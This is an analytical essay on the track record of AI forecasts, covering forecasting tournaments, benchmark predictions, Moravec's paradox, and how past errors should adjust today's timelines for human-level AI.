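The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, since general improvement in language models raised all four scores. If we treat them as a single event, they support the experts' forecasts only about two to four times as strongly as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would raise that to about 65 times.

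Both groups were too skeptical about AI, but they were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

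This is strong evidence against a general habit of overestimating or underestimating technology. A superforecaster who responded to the AI results by expecting everything sooner would have done even worse on hydrogen. The experts tended to expect faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of these participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did far worse. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly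 better than the no-change baseline but not to beat the trend.

The institute explains that the baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely disasters, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result doesn't show that a straight-line extrapolation would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. People who worry about AI and people who don't were about equally good at near-term questions, so neither side can cite its short-run accuracy to support its long-run opinions.

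### Benchmarks since 2021

In an earlier contest in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on two AI benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. They underestimated progress, and did so again in his follow-up for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. However, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

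The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its late 2025 survey included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed.

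The five-year forecast came true within weeks, but the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and 14% would have been about two. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them they solved three different ones. The forecast was almost certainly too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

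The panel's forecasts about longer tasks follow a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. On 20 April 2026 the record was an hour and a half. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

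That result had already passed the public's forecast, with more than seven months left for the record to rise. The experts' forecast had implied a doubling about every seven months. If the horizon grew at that pace from the Mythos figure, it would end the year above six hours. The forecasters seem to have chosen a reasonable growth rate, but a single release made their forecasts too low.

People who expected rapid progress made better forecasts about benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was optimistic by almost any standard. The last column of the table below shows the actual improvement divided by the forecast improvement.

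| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning projects | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

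The geometric mean of the last column is 1.15, so the optimists were slightly too skeptical on average. Raising every forecast gain by 15% would still have left their Cybench forecast far too low and would have made their SWE-bench forecast worse. Some optimists had expected companies not to publish high security scores for fear of alarming people, and adjusting for the speed of AI progress would not correct that mistake about companies' behaviour.

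The people with short timelines did no better than those with longer ones. Epoch AI suggests that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off if they don't think benchmarks measure how close we are to it.

A forecaster's familiarity with the subject matters as well. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Miles Brundage, who later made the bet with Gary Marcus, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 for his AI forecasts for 2017. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a vague sense that a field was fashionable.

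### Moravec's paradox

The split between language tasks and manual tasks in the 2016 survey fits Moravec's paradox, named for the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection refined our ancestors' ability to see, balance and grasp so thoroughly that we use these skills without noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently. It feels hard because we are not very good at it, and our performance may be much easier for a machine to match. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

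The researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have based their forecasts on how difficult the tasks felt. Their median forecast was that AI would take 5.5 years to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, and 35 years to match the best students in the Putnam math competition. AI systems have since done extremely well at Putnam problems. Robots can fold clothes in demonstrations, but by 2025 they were still slower than people. Brooks was much more cautious about household tasks, and his predicted dates have mostly held up.

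The paradox doesn't explain everything. Moravec expected perception to be hard for AI, but AI learned to transcribe speech and sort unfamiliar pictures earlier than forecast or nearly on time. Chess is the kind of abstract task he considered easy, but it took four times as long as Simon forecast. Knowing which of two tasks is easier isn't enough to predict when AI will do either.

The supply of data is a rival explanation to Moravec's paradox. Companies could train language models on much of the text ever published, and there are also huge collections of pictures and recordings. No comparable record exists of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt, so robot builders have to collect that data slowly with real machines or approximate it in simulation. Both explanations predict that laundry will lag behind essays. The data explanation does better on speech and pictures, which are perceptual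 tasks with plenty of data.

Driving falls somewhere between laundry and the Putnam. It takes perception, but the driver controls only a wheel and pedals, and companies can record millions of miles of driving. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do a truck driver's job within ten years. Driverless taxis now work in several American cities, and a few firms have trucks that drive themselves on some Texas highways. A judge could reasonably call the 2016 forecast right or slightly early. The forecasts for laundry and the Putnam were much further off, in opposite directions.

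### Capability and deployment

A machine may be able to do a job long before many people use it, so a forecast about capability can look too optimistic to someone who measures adoption. The 2016 survey covered only what a top laboratory could do. Levermore counted only what somebody had publicly done, because that was all he could check, and he acknowledged that this made his count conservative.

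His verdict on translation shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. He marked amateur-standard translation as unmet partly because organisations still paid untrained bilingual people to translate between English and Chinese, but he conceded that this might be "business lagging behind".

The researchers gave Angry Birds a 90% chance of being achieved within ten years, the highest of any task on the list. Levermore thinks nobody achieved it mostly because no laboratory seriously tried. He guessed, after less than fifteen minutes' thought, that if the top laboratories had spent a year on Angry Birds, laundry and two other unmet game tasks, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of the four. Under the survey's definition, a game that a laboratory could have won but ignored should count as a success for the researchers.

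We can check these explanations against the eight tasks that the researchers gave at least a 50% chance of being achieved by 2026 but that a strict judge would still mark as unmet.

| Unmet tasks | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry, assembling any Lego set | Moravec's paradox, or a shortage of robot data |
| Angry Birds, StarCraft | Nobody kept trying |
| Translation, reading aloud, Atari, imitating Taylor Swift | Strict marking; a generous judge would accept all four |

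Moravec's paradox accounts for two of the eight, and for the surprisingly early success in the Putnam. It does not explain the misses in StarCraft and Angry Birds. The gap between capability and deployment matters mainly for translation, because the survey asked about feasibility. It would matter far more for forecasts about jobs, prices or sales.

Deployment sometimes outpaces expectations. The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the right one was about $6.4 billion. But even from the right figure, the tripling that the most optimistic of them tended to predict would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers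 or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### Small samples and related tasks

Many of the 32 tasks depend on the same technology, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent tasks would. ChatGPT met five of the tasks at once. If language models had stalled in 2021, most of the successes in the language group would not have happened, and the researchers would have looked too optimistic.

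Statisticians allow for this by asking how many independent tasks would carry as much information as the related ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks and ρ is the average correlation between their outcomes. With 32 tasks, the effective number of independent tasks is about eight if the correlation is 0.1 and about three if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for this list, but the ChatGPT episode suggests that it isn't small. With three independent observations, the standard error on the share of tasks met is more than 25 percentage points, so the near match between 12.9 expected and 12 met could easily be luck.

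The samples are also small. Only 24 people judged StarCraft, split between two versions of the question, so each median rests on about a dozen opinions. The physical group has only three tasks, and two unmet ones are too few to show that researchers overestimate robotics in general. Brooks's longer list of robot forecasts does make that more plausible.

All these surveys and tournaments also cover roughly the same decade, when one method improved faster than almost anyone expected. Enthusiasts in the 1960s made the opposite error on language, promising good machine translation long before it arrived. The evidence from 2016 to 2026 can't show whether forecasters generally underestimate progress on language tasks or only underestimated this method. More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial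 general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

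## How far a past record should change a forecast made today

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results published in September 2026, notes that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18.

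Someone who knows the history could adjust that forecast in four ways. They could move the date later, because optimists' dates have so often been too early, or earlier, because machines keep doing things skeptics ruled out. They could keep the date and widen the range around it, as Armstrong and colleagues would. They could also adjust the forecasts only for some kinds of work.

### Moving the date later

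The best case for a later date rests on selection bias rather than on Simon's or Minsky's record. In its 2015 review, AI Impacts judged that predictions of human-level AI are probably too early by something like decades, because optimists are more likely to become experts and forecasts of early dates are more likely to be published. If both are still true, today's published dates need the same kind of correction as those of 1965, even though different people made them.

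Insiders are still more optimistic than outsiders. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

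Selection may not fully explain the staff's optimism, because they also report saving more time with AI. Of the staff, 59% said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use it at work. Some of their optimism may therefore come from knowledge, but the survey gap can't show how much is due to knowledge and how much to selection.

Adjusting the 2042 forecast for the optimism of company staff would also correct a bias that the sample mostly lacks. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six academic venues in 2023 and analyzed answers from 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks this sample probably under-represents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues.

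The dates researchers give for human-level AI in surveys have not kept moving later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a 2011 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, then 39 years away. If researchers had kept answering "39 years", they would have said 2063 in 2024.

The surveys in between differed, though. Bostrom's next survey, with Vincent Müller, had a median of 2040, but 72 of its 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 were leading experts, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only AI Impacts' rounds are close to comparable, and their forecasts were 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042.

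### Discounting the skeptics

*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the latest five-yearly report by the expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel lists creative work, mathematics and software as "fields that were believed to be beyond [AI's] reach". It adds that few people predicted today's AI even five years ago, and that the next five years should be as surprising if the pace holds.

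A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 went further and argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, it placed machine intelligence in a line with Copernicus and Darwin, whose theories also took away a privileged place from humans. This list, like the earlier one, includes only ideas that proved right. It leaves out the astronomer Percival Lowell, who wrongly argued around 1900 that intelligent beings had dug canals on Mars, which would also have made humans less special.

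The argument is stronger if it rests on the skeptics' reasons rather than the number of mistakes they made. Mortimer Taube argued that translation takes intuition, which he said computers can't have, but computers now translate. We should therefore discount the same argument when someone uses it to rule out another job. Taube's mistake doesn't weaken Rodney Brooks's doubts about household robots, which he bases on how little they have improved since 2018.

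Most of the refuted claims were also about single skills, while the current dispute is about all skills together. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, asked Fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. A quarter said "never", 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, and nobody chose the next ten. Those ten years have now passed, and the Fellows were right about them unless current systems count as superintelligent.

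### Few independent cases

In both arguments, each mistake counts as independent evidence. But the early optimists talked to each other. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime, and added, "I believe that Simon and his colleagues share this view" (quoted in Muehlhauser). If the correlation between five such forecasts is 0.8, which is a guess, they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

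The skeptics' mistakes are not independent either. Within a few years, large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data became capable at creative work, mathematics and software. Someone who wrongly expected those networks to stall would have been wrong about all three fields for the same reason.

AI methods and computers have also changed. When Claude Shannon reviewed the field in 1963, simulated nerve nets had a few thousand cells at most, and he expected few spectacular results from them for a decade or two. Simon's forecasts rested instead on hand-written rules of thumb. The failure of those forecasts is much weaker evidence about neural networks than about hand-written rules on the computers of the day.

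How much the absence of human-level AI so far should change a forecast depends on when we start counting. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened, and it makes the median remaining wait one year longer than the number of years already passed without the event. If we start at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, 70 years have passed and the median date for human-level AI is 2097. If we start in 2012, when deep learning became the dominant approach, 14 years have passed and the median is 2041. The rule doesn't determine which start year is right.

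### Forecasters who know the history

Correcting a forecast for past optimism assumes that forecasters haven't already done so. Muehlhauser thinks researchers remembered the failure of the early hype after about 1973. In a 1982 *Fortune* article, Patrick Winston of MIT complained, "We're being whipsawed by our history", and worried that romantic expectations would end in disappointment again. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, near the peak of the expert-systems boom, to warn their colleagues.

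Suppose researchers privately think human-level AI is 12 years away but say 18 because they remember the overoptimistic forecasts of the 1960s. A reader who multiplies 18 by 1.5 for the same reason corrects for those forecasts twice and gets 27 years, more than double the researchers' original estimate.

Nobody has measured how large this private allowance is, but people do revise their forecasts, and not always in the right direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes a group surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, whose 50% date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 a much larger sample of researchers gave a 50% date of 2047.

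Superforecasters, who lagged the specialists on AI in the 2022 tournament, seem to have revised their forecasts too. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Moving the superforecasters' dates earlier because of their 2022 record may correct for an error they have already fixed.

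### A person's record or a position's

Simon died in 2001 and Minsky in 2016. Most people who now expect human-level AI soon never predicted it for 1980, and most who doubt it never said that computers couldn't play chess. The earlier mistakes were made by other people who held similar positions, so they aren't evidence of poor judgment or bad habits in most of today's forecasters.

A position's record can still supply a baseline, as in the rule of succession. It can also reveal a selection effect that persists even as the people holding the position change, as AI Impacts argues. But it can't show that a particular person forecasts badly.

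When a living forecaster has a record, we can use it to adjust his current forecast. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", a claim that Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares with the views of a panel of experts. The outer limit of his forecast was three years. On the evidence most favourable to him, his forecast about AI-written code took 1.8 to 2 times its outer limit to come true. If this forecast is late by the same factor, it would come true around the second half of 2030. Simon's chess forecast took 4 times its limit, and that factor would move the date to the start of 2037.

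One forecast with a six-month limit is weak evidence for correcting a three-year one, but it comes from the same man and concerns the same technology and a related question. Elon Musk's record is easier to use. *Gizmodo* reports that in late 2024 he again predicted machines smarter than any single human, this time by the end of 2025. He has now missed this milestone often enough that we can discount his next date without relying on evidence from the 1960s.

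*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on general intelligence specifically. Their calibration can only be judged from forecasts of smaller events, and it may not carry over.

### Widening the range

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that every kind of AI prediction needs more uncertainty. AI Impacts doubts individual forecasts because their dates differ by a century or so, which means many must be badly wrong, and because AI shares several features with fields where experts predict poorly. It still thinks the forecasts as a group may be fairly informative.

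Advice to widen a forecast's range is useful only if it comes with an amount. In 1959, I. J. Good allowed for a factor of 1.5 in either direction around his guess, but the wait has been at least 3.3 times as long as he expected. For a forecast today of an 18-year wait, a factor of 3.3 in both directions gives a range from about 2030 to the early 2080s.

Widening a forecast does not mean predicting slower progress. If the factor marks one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the probability lies inside the range.

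| Factor either side of 18 years | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance after 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 3.3 | 18% | 22% |

Someone who argues that we needn't prepare for AI this decade because nobody can predict it is allowing for slower progress than forecast, but not for faster progress.

The researchers' combined forecast may already be wide enough. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a curve with that early tail has a standard deviation of about a factor of four. Much of the width comes from averaging people who disagree, so the individuals may still be overconfident. But a headline that gives only "2047" or "2042" leaves out the uncertainty that Armstrong and colleagues wanted.

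### Correcting one kind of task at a time

When Alexander Kruel interviewed the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson about human-level AI, Nilsson said the question "really should be divided into each of the many components of intelligence". He then asked instead when AI would do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people do. Dividing the question fits the surveys of the past decade better, since researchers underestimated AI in language and mathematics and overestimated it in games and robotics.

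Correcting the forecasts for desk work and physical work separately could push the 2042 date later, because machines can't do *every* task until they can do the one that takes longest to automate. Suppose researchers expect desk work to take 10 years from 2024 and physical work 18. If the track record justifies multiplying the first wait by 0.6 and the second by 1.5, the waits become six and 27 years. Machines could then do desk work by 2030, but the date for "every task" would move from 2042 to 2051.

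Each correction also rests on fewer cases, since the 2016 list had only three physical tasks. A critic who chooses the categories after seeing the results can make almost any correction look justified. If AI speeds up robotics research, the two corrections aren't independent.

### What would justify a factor of 1.5

| Correction to the 18-year wait | Wait | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 2042 |
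| 1.5 times later | 27 years | 2051 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 12 years | 2036 |

Levermore tried both shifts on the 2016 survey's task forecasts, and both made the scores worse, so neither can be the default.

Moving the forecast to 2051 requires progress at two thirds of the pace the researchers assumed, or the same pace with a nine-year stall. Good's factor of 3.3 from the 1960s would imply a slowdown of this size if it were given one third of its full weight on a logarithmic scale, which reduces it to about 1.5. But one third seems high for a mathematician's guess about a different technology. More recent evidence would count for more. The initial self-assessment of *AI 2027* estimated that progress was running at 65% of its forecast pace, which is close to two thirds, but *AI 2027* had forecast far faster progress than the surveyed researchers. The best support would be evidence that several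 of the survey respondents' own forecasts had been too early, especially for physical work.

Signs that current methods lack something would help as well. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October 2026, in which 52.4% thought general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough. They didn't necessarily think it was far off. In the same poll, 66% thought general intelligence already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views.

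For 2036, it would be enough if progress kept to the expected pace until the end of 2030 and then went twice as fast. The most likely cause of such a speedup would be AI accelerating AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the best evidence for this. Anthropic's researchers estimated that one of its models made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think they overstated the gain. By April 2026, that model beat people at AI research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

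Most of these figures come from companies that sell the systems, and they cover only research done on a computer, whereas the survey asked about every task. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The evidence is good enough to take 2036 seriously, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that AI will be able to do physical work such as plumbing.

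The survey's past revisions are another reason to forecast an earlier date. Its 50% year moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. Researchers who expect to revise in the same direction next year should make that revision now. But the pattern can't continue for long, because if the 50% year moved five years earlier every year, it would be the current year by the end of 2027, whatever machines could do by then.

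The wording of the question matters more than either factor. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% year was 2098, which made the wait more than four times as long. Dividing that wait by 1.5 still gives 2073. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The analysis also adds some uncertainty. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps take judgment (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Those judgments may be why *Portfolio* gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while Grace and colleagues gave 2060.

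### The record in current arguments

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) shows how people who expect fast progress use the record. It reviews the failures of AI systems at research, notes that nearly all of them involved models that companies have since replaced, and concludes: "None of them is evidence about what the next model cannot do." The argument rests on six years in which models improved predictably with more computing power and data, though the paper concedes that a plateau could still come.

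A past record should have some effect on a forecast made today. One failure by an old model tells us little about its successor, but a failure that persists through five successive models is decent evidence that the sixth will share it. Gary Marcus used this reasoning on the skeptical side when he predicted that hallucinations and reasoning mistakes would "continue" in 2025. Rodney Brooks did the same in 2026 when he forecast that the dexterity of working robots would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" for another decade.

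Both sides extrapolate, but they hold different things constant. Marcus and Brooks assume that a gap between machines and people will persist, while the paper on AI agents assumes that the rate of improvement will. In the 2022 tournament, extrapolating the trend was the harder baseline to beat. Where a trend exists, that result modestly favors forecasters who expect fast progress. Robot hands have no agreed measure of progress, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

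### Judging "they were wrong before"

1. Did the same people make the earlier mistake, or people who held a similar opinion?
2. What did they predict, in their own words, and was it the same kind of task?
3. How many of their other forecasts came true or are still open?
4. How many separate mistakes were there, once we group those that share a cause?
5. Are they giving the same reason now as they did then?
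6. Have they already adjusted for it?
7. By what factor should the date move, and would the person making the argument apply that factor to forecasters on their own side?
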